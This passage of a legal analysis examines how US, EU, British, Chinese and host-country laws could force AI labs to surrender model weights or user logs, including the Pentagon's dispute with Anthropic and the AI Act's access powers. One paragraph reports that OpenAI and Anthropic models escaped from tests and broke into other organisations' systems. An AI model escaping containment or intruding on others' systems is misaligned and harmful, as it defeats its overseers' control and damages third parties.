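The Commerce Department can override both grounds for rejection, and the dispute would then depend on the statute itself. A lab also has a harder time claiming that it never supplies weights if it publishes the weights of some models or installs its models on customers' computers.

The allocation power has broader wording but is a poor fit for model weights. Governments allocate scarce things, and anyone with a weights file can copy it. Chips are scarce, so an allocation order would make more sense for reserving the computers that run a model. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a finding that a material is "scarce and critical" as a condition for using Title I, but the statute applies that condition only when the president controls the general distribution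 of a material in the marketplace. A lab probably couldn't resist an order for one copy by pointing to the lack of such a finding.

A demand for a copy of the weights may be easier to defend in court than a demand for retraining, although it gives the government more. Rozenshtein compares forced retraining to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, which one magistrate judge refused to order. Officials who had the weights could retrain the model themselves, without ordering the lab's staff to build anything.

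But the blogger jhallard, drawing on a few years of technical work at a frontier lab, argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that a model obtained by force would fall behind its closed competitors within a quarter. The post is a thought experiment and does not discuss the law, but its argument implies that a government that wanted to keep up would have to demand models the lab had not yet trained, which would be new products by any definition.

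If Title I covers weights, it probably reaches both of Lab A's foreign copies, because the order would go to Lab A, as a subpoena would. The US cloud company is a less promising target, since it doesn't sell Lab A's weights.

### The Act's expiry date

Most of the DPA will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress acts. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the expiry date from 30 September and changed nothing else in the Act. According to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, the Senate passed the stopgap funding law by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, and the president signed it in early September. The American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* lists the DPA among the programmes that the law continued.

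H.R. 7688, which a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April 2026, would extend the Act to September 2031 but restrict Title I to addressing a national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency that the government has formally declared. This would rule out using Title I in an ordinary contract dispute, but it may constrain the president less than it appears to, because the president decides when to declare a national emergency. As of 13 August, the Congressional Research Service had found no companion bill in the Senate.

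### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The threat to use the DPA against Anthropic came out of a disagreement over contract terms. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the facts up to the end of February, most of which neither side disputes.

- Autumn 2025: The Pentagon wanted to put Anthropic's model Claude on a new internal platform. It told the company to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.
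- 9 January 2026: Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.
- 24 February: Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. Alternatively, he might use the DPA to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions.
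- 26 February: Amodei publicly refused.
- 27 February: At 3:47 p.m., before the deadline had passed, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company.
- March: The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic under two different statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. The company therefore had to sue in two courts, which it did on 9 March. On 26 March the California court temporarily blocked one of the designations.
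- 8 April: The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case.
- 27 August: The California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing.
- 3 September: Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei, said that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).
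- 25 September: The Washington appeals court upheld the designation before it, with one judge dissenting.
- 13 October: Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

Anthropic has therefore defeated one designation, subject to any appeal, but the other remains in force. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order on foreign users was a separate matter.

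Neither side says the Pentagon demanded the weights. The Pentagon already had access to the model, and the California court found that Anthropic's usage policy was "a purely contractual limit". The company couldn't see directly how the military used Claude, had no technical way to enforce the policy, and had no back door into the model once it was running on a national security system. Removing the restrictions would have changed the Pentagon's contractual obligations without giving it any more access to the model.

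The government also never issued an order under the DPA, so no court has decided whether one would have been lawful. The threat to use the DPA counted against the government in California. The judge observed that using it would have meant Anthropic was essential to national security, which was hard to reconcile with calling the company a threat. Rozenshtein had noticed the same contradiction the day after the meeting.

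The dispute shows how much pressure a government can apply without a power to compel. Rozenshtein pointed out that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change Anthropic's behaviour. Anthropic didn't change its behaviour, and it then lost its defence contracts. The company argued in its request for a rehearing that the September ruling leaves US firms open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. A lab that depended more heavily on government contracts might hand over a copy of its weights to avoid the same treatment, wherever it stored them.

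### Other emergency powers

Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 still lets the president order goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces. If a company refuses to supply them, the government can take over its plant and run it, paying fair compensation. It would be hard to argue that a general-purpose model is exclusively for the armed forces, though a version built for the military might qualify. The power to seize a plant doesn't extend to a data centre in Frankfurt or the UAE. But if officials lawfully took over Lab A's US offices, they might be able to use its computers to download the weights from both sites.

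The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 gives the president wide control over property in which a foreign country or person has an interest, once he has declared an emergency. He can freeze the property and demand records of transactions in it, but he can confiscate it only in narrower circumstances, such as when the United States is engaged in armed hostilities. If a foreign lab kept its weights with a US cloud company, the president might use this law to stop the lab from retrieving them, but freezing the weights wouldn't entitle officials to run the model.

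### Section 702 and foreign intelligence

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect foreigners' communications with the help of US companies. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify the kinds of foreign intelligence they want, for up to a year at a time. A special court reviews the certification and the rules for choosing targets and handling their data, but it doesn't approve individual targets. The government then sends companies secret directives to provide whatever information, facilities or assistance the collection needs. A company can challenge a directive before the same court, which can also punish companies that disobey.

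The duty to assist falls on telephone companies, both kinds of provider that the SCA covers, and other communications firms with access to messages. In 2024 Congress added any other service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, or could be used to, but exempted homes, hotels, restaurants and community facilities. The change followed a ruling that one company, reportedly a data-centre operator, fell outside the old definition. Lab A's US cloud company was already covered. The wider definition mainly matters for firms that rent out space or maintain machines, though it would also make it harder for an AI lab to argue that a chatbot isn't a communications service.

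Although many companies must assist, the law limits whom the agencies may target. A target must be a foreigner whom the government reasonably believes to be outside the United States, and a significant purpose of the collection must be to obtain foreign intelligence. The law treats a company incorporated in the United States as a US person, so the government can't target Lab A, even to obtain a file in Frankfurt or the UAE. It also can't target one of Lab A's foreign employees as a pretext for targeting the company.

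A foreign lab's weights are a more plausible target. If a lab with ties to a foreign military kept its weights with a US cloud company, the weights could reveal what that military's AI systems can do, which is foreign intelligence in the ordinary sense. The government would still need a certification that covered the subject, and a court might question whether a surveillance law extends to copying a company's main asset. Collecting the weights just to use the model would be harder to justify, because the purpose would not be to learn about anyone.

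A US agency could also collect Lab A's own weights by accident. If a thief abroad stole them and stored them in an account with a US provider, an agency targeting the thief might obtain the file. Privacy rules would then restrict what the agency could keep and share about Lab A.

Logs fit Section 702 much better. If an agency is targeting a foreign official who uses Lab A's chatbot, the prompts and answers are what the law was meant to let it collect. The statute doesn't specify where the data must be stored, and the duty falls on the provider, so it probably covers logs in Frankfurt that Lab A or its US cloud company can retrieve. The UAE firm would have to assist only if a US court had authority over it.

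Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, but collection could continue under existing authorisations and directives, which the law's transition rules keep valid until they expire. Since a certification lasts no more than a year, those in force at the lapse should run out by June 2027. The Senate Appropriations Committee drafted extensions of the DPA and two cybersecurity laws for the September stopgap law, but not of Section 702. A lab that receives a directive should check whether Congress has since revived the law and, if not, which certification the directive relies on. A directive sent to a new company after the lapse would be easier to challenge than one already in effect.

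### A bill that would require developers to provide weights

Congress could avoid many of these difficulties by passing a law specifically about weights. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938). It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to provide the materials the programme needed on request. The bill expressly lists model weights among the possible materials, along with code, training data and details of the training process.

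The bill would bar developers from releasing a covered model without complying, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day. It would also require the department to give Congress options for controlling artificial superintelligence, including nationalisation. The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee, and it has not become law.

The bill applies to the developer, so Lab A could not avoid it by keeping its weights in Frankfurt or the UAE. It would also cover foreign labs that wanted to offer their models in the United States. A French or Chinese lab might then have to choose between giving its weights to a US agency and leaving the US market. No existing US power forces that choice on foreign labs so directly.

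Developers could still dispute the form of access. The bill covers materials "necessary" for the testing programme, and a lab could argue that it need not hand over the weights because officials can test the model on the lab's computers. The department might reply that some tests, such as retraining a model to see what it can do without its safeguards, are more reliable when the tester controls the weights.

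### Constitutional limits

In April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The Court held that a president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to seize private property, and that a wartime need for steel did not supply it. Two statutes allowed seizures, including the old Title II of the Defense Production Act (DPA), but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions.

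A president who relied on no statute when ordering Lab A to surrender its weights would face the same objection. In his influential concurrence in *Youngstown*, Justice Jackson argued that presidential power is strongest when Congress has authorised an action and weakest when the president acts against its wishes. Lab A could argue that Congress rejected this kind of seizure when it let Title II expire. The government would reply that Title I provides enough authorisation, so the dispute would again depend on whether weights are a product. Locating the weights abroad would help the president very little, because the order would still be directed at a US company.

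If Congress authorises the government to take weights, the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" for private property. The leading case on secret information is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data on its pesticides, and the agency wanted to use the data to assess other companies' products and to publish some of it. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property. Monsanto could claim compensation for data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law guaranteed confidentiality. It could not do so for data submitted after 1978, because it then knew how the agency might use the data and chose to submit it in return for permission to sell its products.

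Weights that a lab keeps secret are very likely trade secrets too. But in *Monsanto*, the Court refused to stop the agency from using the data, because the company could sue for payment afterwards. A lab might similarly have to hand over its weights first and argue about their price later. That price would be hard to set. The government would say that the lab had lost little because it still had its own copy, while the lab would point to the risk of theft and what a buyer would pay for the weights.

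The *Monsanto* ruling on data submitted after 1978 could also help the government defend the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. The government could argue that a lab accepts a bargain, as Monsanto did, when it hands over its weights in exchange for permission to release a model. The lab's best answer is *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay for raisins it required growers to set aside. The Court distinguished *Monsanto*, reasoning that selling raisins is not a special benefit for which the government can demand property in return. Courts would have to decide whether releasing a frontier model is more like selling a pesticide or selling raisins. The government would stress the danger of the models, and would probably have the stronger argument for the most capable ones.

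Labs could also rely on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Rozenshtein suggests that training a model may involve editorial choices, in which case forcing a lab to remove its safeguards would make the lab express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some decisions by social media companies about what to show users are protected expression, but several justices doubted how far this extends to algorithms. Whether this protection covers training a model is unsettled.

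The argument is weaker against a demand for a copy. Lab A would not have to change its model or publish anything, and companies regularly have to give the government documents containing their own opinions. Lab A would have a better claim if officials demanded the weights to punish it for criticising them. The California court accepted a retaliation claim of that kind from Anthropic, while the Washington appeals court found no constitutional violation in the designation it reviewed. Because a retaliation claim depends on the officials' motives, winning one would not protect Lab A from a later demand made for a legitimate reason.

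## Orders from the EU, Britain, China and host governments

Lab A answers to US courts because it is a Delaware company. Other governments need a different connection to it, usually its sales to their residents or its staff and servers on their territory. The European Union relies mainly on sales, and a regulation it adopted in July 2026 expressly mentions official access to model weights.

### Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act

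The EU's 2024 AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which include the models behind all the leading chatbots. The chapter binds any company that places such a model on the EU market, whether or not the company is based in the EU, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. It applies wherever the weights are held, so if Lab A sells access to its model in the EU, the Act covers the copy in the UAE as well as the one in Frankfurt.

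The European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand documents under Article 91, including the technical documentation that labs must keep on how they trained and tested a model. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, it can also demand any additional information it needs to check whether a lab has complied with the Act. That could include details of the training data or extracts from internal logs. It probably doesn't cover the weights, because Article 92 deals separately with access to the model.

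Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether the lab has complied, if the documents don't settle that, or to investigate a systemic risk such as large-scale hacking. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Article 92 also lets it request access to the model through an API, which lets software send the model prompts, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

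A lab that refuses access or documents risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with $30 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $900 million. The European Commission's *Article 101* also mentions periodic penalty payments, which would grow for as long as the lab refused, but sets no rate. A lab might well pay $900 million to keep its weights. Article 93 is the more serious threat, because it allows the Commission to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market.

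The Commission gained these enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 staff. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* says they concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

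In October the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The companies may have a defence because the Act exempts research, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether this exemption covers a model that escapes during testing.

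In early December a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission has therefore used Article 91 against AI labs, but no Article 92 demand for access is publicly known.

### Whether access can mean a copy of the weights

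Article 92 doesn't mention weights. The Commission filled that gap with the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out how evaluations work. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* gives 10 August as the date it took effect. The access that the Commission requests may include:

- the source code and the model weights;
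- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while evaluators interact with it;
- "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider".

The Commission can also require a lab to turn off logging of the evaluators' activity, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality.

The regulation neither grants nor rules out a right to take away a copy of the weights. To argue for one, the Commission would start with the clause on employees, since some employees can presumably download the weights. It could add that a lab may not impose constraints that "materially impede" an evaluation, and that some tests involve retraining the model. Article 78 of the Act, on confidentiality, also requires authorities to delete data they no longer need, which implies that they will sometimes hold a lab's data.

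Lab A would have the better argument. People can have access to a file that never leaves its owner's computers, and nobody would read "access to the infrastructure" as a right to remove the servers. Evaluators can retrain a model on the lab's own chips without taking a copy. The regulation requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", and Article 78 limits authorities to strictly necessary data. An implementing regulation also can't create powers the underlying law doesn't contain, so Lab A could ask the EU courts to hold that a demand for a copy went beyond Article 92.

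The Commission could therefore probably order Lab A lawfully to let officials work with the weights on the lab's own machines, but it would find an order to deliver a copy hard to defend if a test on those machines could answer its question.

Industry groups objected even to the idea of access. *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in March that a draft of the regulation already covered weights and hosting infrastructure. CCIA Europe (2026), which represents technology companies, called the access unlimited and disproportionate. The software industry group BSA warned that giving third parties access to weights could compromise security, safety and intellectual property. It also wanted the Commission to drop source code from the list, a weaker request because Article 92 itself names source code. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which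 campaigns on AI risks, supported the broad wording as a clarification of the Act. The Commission kept weights in the final text but extended the minimum time labs have to answer preliminary findings from 14 days to 21.

The AI Office's plans suggest that it would rather send people to the model than bring the model to Brussels. In November it asked experts for proposals on "embedded evaluations", in which outside evaluators work inside a lab for an extended period with access like an employee's. In its *Call for participants*, the European Commission asks whether these evaluators should see training data, internal logs and unreleased models. Embedded evaluations would spare the Commission from storing the weights. A small office that held copies of several labs' models would be an obvious target for foreign spies, even though officials and appointed experts must protect business secrets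 and the Commission must check an expert's security arrangements beforehand.

### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 regulates online platforms. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has designated them. The Commission can require these companies to explain their algorithms and provide access to them. It can also inspect a company's premises and copy records, powers that Article 92 of the AI Act doesn't provide. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover.

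An AI lab comes under these powers only if it runs a designated service. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, well above the threshold for designation. The Commission has already used the DSA on X, the social network that xAI bought in 2025. In January 2025 it requested internal documents on X's recommendation algorithm and access to some of X's technical interfaces. A year later it opened an investigation into X's use of Grok, after people used the chatbot to make sexualised images of real people. None of its published demands was for Grok's weights.

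The Commission can use its DSA powers only to check compliance with the DSA, such as the duty to reduce the spread of illegal content. Officials can find out whether Grok makes illegal images by sending it prompts and reading X's internal documents, so they would struggle to justify demanding a copy of the model as well.

### The e-Evidence Regulation

Since 18 August 2026, the e-Evidence Regulation has let authorities in one EU country order a service provider's office or representative in another to hand over electronic evidence for a criminal case. Like the CLOUD Act, it applies wherever the provider stores the data, and it covers foreign providers that offer services in the EU. Denmark doesn't take part. A provider normally has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency, and the maximum fine is 2% of worldwide turnover.

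A judge must issue or approve an order for the contents of a user's files, and the offence must usually carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. In some cases the issuing authority must also notify the country where it sends the order. That country then has ten days to object, as Salgado (2025) told the US Congress in *Written Testimony of Richard Salgado*.

The regulation covers communications services, domain-name services, and online services that store or process data for their users, if storage is a defining part of the service. Lab A's cloud company clearly qualifies, but a chatbot may not, because people use it for the answers even though it also stores their conversations. European courts may therefore face a dispute like the American one over whether the SCA covers AI labs. If they decide the regulation doesn't cover chatbots, prosecutors could still seek logs under national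 law or through another government.

Weights that a cloud company stores for a lab fit this regulation better than they fit section 2713. The regulation defines content as any data in digital format, "such as text, voice, videos, images and sound", apart from subscriber and traffic data, so a court wouldn't have to decide whether a file of weights is a communication. Lab A could object that all the examples are things people say or make, but "such as" normally introduces examples without limiting the category.

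However, the order must be necessary and proportionate in a particular criminal case, so a ministry couldn't use the regulation to acquire a model for itself. Prosecutors must also generally approach the business that controls the data before they go to its cloud provider, unless that would harm the investigation. The US Justice Department gives its prosecutors similar advice, but the European rule is binding. Like section 2713, the regulation doesn't require a provider to decrypt anything. No order for weights under the regulation is publicly known.

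### Britain and the limit in KBR

In 2017 Britain's Serious Fraud Office was investigating a British subsidiary of KBR, a US engineering company, for suspected bribery. When an executive of the parent company came to London for a meeting, officials handed her a notice demanding documents that the parent held abroad. They issued it under the Criminal Justice Act 1987, which allows up to six months in prison for refusing to comply without a reasonable excuse.

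The UK Supreme Court unanimously cancelled the notice in *R (KBR, Inc) v Director of the Serious Fraud Office* (2021). It found no sign that Parliament had meant the power to reach a foreign company's documents abroad, and the US parent had never done business in Britain. A lower court had ruled that the parent's "sufficient connection" to the country was enough. The Supreme Court rejected that test because Parliament hadn't written it into the law, and said investigators could ask the US government for help instead.

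The ruling gives much less protection to a British company that keeps its files overseas, because the judges accepted that the same power can require the company to produce them. If engineers at a London subsidiary of Lab A can download the weights, the Serious Fraud Office could serve its notice on the subsidiary and argue that the subsidiary controls them. A lab that wants to rely on *KBR* should therefore check whether its British staff can access the weights.

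### The Investigatory Powers Act and the order to Apple

*KBR* was about one statute, and Parliament can give others a wider reach. It did so in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which governs surveillance by the police and intelligence agencies. The Act applies to "telecommunications operators", including foreign companies that offer communications services to people in Britain. These services include those that help users create, manage or store communications, so they probably include chatbots.

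An interception warrant, which a minister issues and a judge approves, can require an operator to hand over the contents of communications. Knowingly refusing is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. A foreign operator need only take steps that are reasonably practicable, which depends partly on the law of its own country.

An interception warrant suits logs but not weights, because weights aren't messages. The Act's warrants for "equipment interference" come closer, since they can authorise agencies to hack into a computer and obtain communications or "any other information", which could include a file of weights. The agencies would need a purpose such as national security or preventing serious crime. They could ask operators to help, but under the Act courts can enforce the duty to help only against someone in Britain. Breaking into the Frankfurt server without asking anyone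 would be espionage rather than compelled access.

The government can also issue a technical capability notice, which requires an operator to remain able to comply with later warrants and can require it to remove its own encryption. The recipient is not allowed to reveal that the notice exists. The best-documented example is an order to Apple that the Washington Post revealed in February 2025. It reportedly applied to users worldwide and concerned Advanced Data Protection, a setting that encrypts users' cloud backups so that not even Apple can read them.

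Apple withdrew the setting from Britain later that month and challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. In April 2025 the tribunal refused the government's request to keep even the basic details of the case secret.

Politicians from both US parties objected to the order at a hearing recorded in the House Judiciary Committee's *Foreign Influence on American’s Data Through the CLOUD Act* (2025). The subcommittee's Republican chair, Andy Biggs, suggested threatening to end the agreement that lets British authorities request data directly from US companies. Jamie Raskin, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the order was useful to Britain only because of that agreement. With its encryption intact, Apple would have had nothing readable to hand over.

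In August 2025 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The Financial Times reported in October that the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, had issued a new order in September, limited to British users. The Home Office doesn't confirm or deny individual notices, so outsiders can't easily tell whether that order is still in force.

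Britain narrowed the order after US pressure, which suggests that a lab's home government may be able to protect it better than a court can. But the home government has to know about the order, and Salgado warned that Britain's secrecy rules could stop a company from telling even US officials. He also described a newer British power to make operators report planned changes in advance, such as stronger encryption or a different retention period for user data. Applied to an AI lab, this power could delay a plan to keep logs for less time, but it wouldn't give Britain the weights.

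### China's National Intelligence Law

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn of it. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies request that help. Under the law, anyone who obstructs their work can be detained for up to 15 days, unless the conduct also amounts to a crime. The Data Security Law of 2021 more specifically requires companies to cooperate when the police or security agencies need data for national security or a criminal investigation. A company that refuses can be fined up to 500,000 yuan, about $70,000.

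Lawyers disagree about whether China's intelligence law applies abroad. In 2018 two lawyers from the Chinese firm Zhong Lun argued in a statement Huawei filed with US regulators that the law doesn't bind Huawei's foreign subsidiaries. The Swedish firm Mannheimer Swartling concluded in 2019 that it may apply to every company in a Chinese group, and to Chinese citizens living abroad. Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, criticised Zhong Lun's reading and thought the law's wording mattered less than the lack of courts that could restrain the security agencies.

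Clarke's point is especially strong for AI labs whose founders, engineers and main computers are in China. If such a lab keeps weights at a branch in Singapore, an order to headquarters covers them, because a branch is legally part of the company. A Singaporean subsidiary is a separate company, so its directors could cite local law and refuse. But if engineers in Beijing can download the weights, the agencies don't need the subsidiary's consent. The law's reach abroad would be tested only if the subsidiary had blocked its parent's access.

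No order to an AI lab under China's intelligence law is publicly known. This is weak evidence that none exists, because any recipient would have to keep the order secret. Chinese intelligence agencies don't need an order to get the weights that labs such as Moonshot AI publish, but they would need a lab's cooperation to get its logs, training data and unpublished models. Chinese law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without permission.

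### Seizure and requisition where the servers stand

A host state can act even if the lab has no customers or staff there. German prosecutors who think the Frankfurt copy is evidence of a crime can ask a judge for a warrant to search the data centre and seize the servers. They can also order the cloud company to hand them over. An employee who refuses to hand over something in their possession risks a fine of up to €1,000 and up to six months' detention, although suspects are exempt. In 2019 German police raided a data centre in a former NATO bunker that hosted criminal marketplaces and seized hundreds of servers.

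French prosecutors have used such powers on X, which belongs to an AI lab. In July 2025, X said that prosecutors had demanded its recommendation algorithm and live data on all users' posts, and that it had refused. They searched X's Paris office in February 2026, after the investigation had expanded to cover Grok. There is no public sign that they sought Grok's weights, which the Paris office might not have had.

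Governments can also pressure people. Salgado told Congress that some states have harassed and arrested technology companies' employees to make the companies hand over user data. A local data-centre operator is even more exposed, since its business and all its staff may be in the country. A secret order could also stop the operator from warning the lab.

In an emergency, a government may be able to requisition property, meaning take it or use it for public purposes. Germany's requisition law of 1956 covers movable objects needed for defence, and the government must pay for them. German civil law defines an object as something physical, so the requisition law fits a rack of chips better than a file of model weights. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is broader, because emergency regulations under it can provide for the requisition or confiscation of property, with or without compensation.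 In an emergency, though, a government might want the chips more than the weights.

A state that seizes a server may not get a usable model. It may lack the encryption keys or the code, or the server may hold only part of the weights because the lab split them among several machines.

A server that is answering prompts normally holds decrypted weights in its memory. Police who unplug it will usually lose the weights, but technicians who keep it running may be able to copy them. A secret order to a cooperative operator is therefore more dangerous to a lab than a raid. Some chips encrypt data in memory, which makes copying the weights much harder.

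Encryption also fails if the keys are on the seized machine. In 2016, at the request of the Netherlands, Canadian police copied the servers of Ennetcom, a Dutch company that sold encrypted phones. The keys were on the servers too, so Dutch investigators could read many of the 3.6 million messages stored there.

### Lab A's copy in the Emirates

UAE prosecutors can search the data centre under local law for the copy on their territory. Lab A gains little by choosing a site in one of the country's financial free zones, which have their own commercial laws and courts but are still subject to federal criminal law. The prosecutors could also order the local firm to cooperate. If the firm belonged to a group like G42, an Emirati technology company whose chairman is also the country's national security adviser, the government might not need a formal order.

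If Lab A uses the site to store an encrypted backup, the government couldn't use the weights without the keys. If the site is serving customers, the firm's technicians may be able to reach the decrypted weights. Lab A could cut off the keys and shut the model down once it noticed something wrong, but it couldn't recover any copy already made.

The government could also order Lab A to provide the keys. It would have leverage if the lab had employees in the country or earned a lot of money there, since it could detain the staff or revoke the company's licence. If Lab A only rents servers there, the worst the UAE could easily do is keep the machines and block the service. Lab A would then have to pay to move its operations elsewhere, which would cost far less than the weights are worth.

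## Requests between governments: mutual legal assistance and executive agreements

A state that cannot reach a lab with its own orders can ask another government to obtain the files. It usually does this through a mutual legal assistance treaty (MLAT), under which one state gathers evidence for another's criminal case. Britain and Australia also have executive agreements with the United States, which let their authorities send orders directly to American companies. Both routes can produce logs, though MLATs are slow, and neither is likely to give a foreign government a US lab's weights.

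### An MLAT request from start to finish

Suppose a German prosecutor investigating a fraud wants a suspect's conversations with Lab A's chatbot, which Lab A stores in the United States.

1. The prosecutor writes a request that sets out the facts, the suspected offence, the account and why its contents matter. German police can meanwhile ask US officials to have the logs preserved.
2. Germany's central authority, the office that handles such requests for the whole country, checks the request. It then sends it to its US counterpart, the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs.
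3. Lawyers there compare the request with the treaty and with US law. They often ask for more facts, because a foreign prosecutor who wants the contents of messages must show probable cause, a standard that many other legal systems don't use.
4. A US government lawyer applies to a federal judge, who can issue the same kind of warrant as in an American case.
5. Lab A gives the logs to US officials, who remove anything the warrant doesn't cover.
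6. The Office of International Affairs sends the rest to Germany. The prosecutor can normally use the logs only for the purpose given in the request.

President Obama's review group on surveillance found in December 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer a mutual legal assistance request. A Council of Europe committee concluded a year later that six to 24 months was normal worldwide. The Justice Department told Congress in 2014 that foreign requests had risen by nearly 60% in a decade and that requests for computer records had risen tenfold. These figures predate chatbots, so they are only a rough guide to how long a request for AI logs would take today. In an emergency that threatens someone's life, US law lets a provider disclose data voluntarily without waiting for a formal request to be processed.

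A central authority can also leave a request unanswered. Shalev (2026), in *French Prosecutor Counts 26 Epstein Victims, DOJ Ignores Europe*, cites a Washington Post report that the US Justice Department had not replied to requests from Poland, Norway and Latvia about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

MLATs generally cover only criminal matters. The European Commission therefore can't use one to enforce the AI Act, whose fines are administrative.

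### Why a request for weights would probably fail

Most MLATs let a state refuse a request if helping would harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests. The state receiving the request decides this for itself, and the requesting state cannot appeal to a court. The US government could easily refuse a request for frontier weights on these grounds. In June 2026 it briefly barred all foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, so it would be very unlikely to help a foreign government obtain a complete copy of one.

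A country may also refuse a request if the conduct isn't a crime under its own law. The requirement that it be a crime in both countries is called dual criminality. Many US treaties don't require this for every kind of help. However, a US judge can issue a search warrant for a foreign case only if the conduct would also be a crime in the United States, with a possible sentence of more than a year. Fraud and the theft of trade secrets easily meet this test. Holocaust denial doesn't, because the First Amendment protects it, and most violations of a foreign country's AI safety rules wouldn't either.

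The Office of International Affairs could also object that the request covers far more than is necessary for the case, the same objection a lab might raise to a subpoena for its weights.

Treaties usually encourage a central authority to offer conditional help before refusing a request. The US government could offer to have an expert test the model on Lab A's computers while the foreign investigators watch, and then send them the results. That would give an honest investigator nearly everything a copy of the model could. If the foreign government still insisted on a copy, US officials would have good reason to suspect it wanted the model for another purpose.

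The case for sending weights abroad would probably be strongest if the lab were the victim. If someone in Germany stole Lab A's weights and hid them in an account with a US provider, both governments would want a conviction. Even then, the German court might need only a digital fingerprint of the file and an expert's report.

### The wider treaties

The EU and the United States have had a mutual legal assistance agreement since 2010. It supplements the treaties between the United States and individual EU countries, for example by letting police trace bank accounts and witnesses testify by video. It also bars a state from imposing its general rules on personal data as a condition of handing over evidence. But the agreement keeps the grounds for refusal in the older treaties, so it would not help a European prosecutor who wanted model weights.

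The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime of 2001 has about 80 parties, including the United States, Britain, Germany, France, Canada and Australia. China, Russia and the UAE have not joined. The convention applies to electronic evidence of any crime, and its definition of computer data is broad enough to include weights. It requires members to preserve data quickly for one another and to staff a contact point around the clock. A state can still refuse to hand over the data on grounds of sovereignty, security or essential interests.

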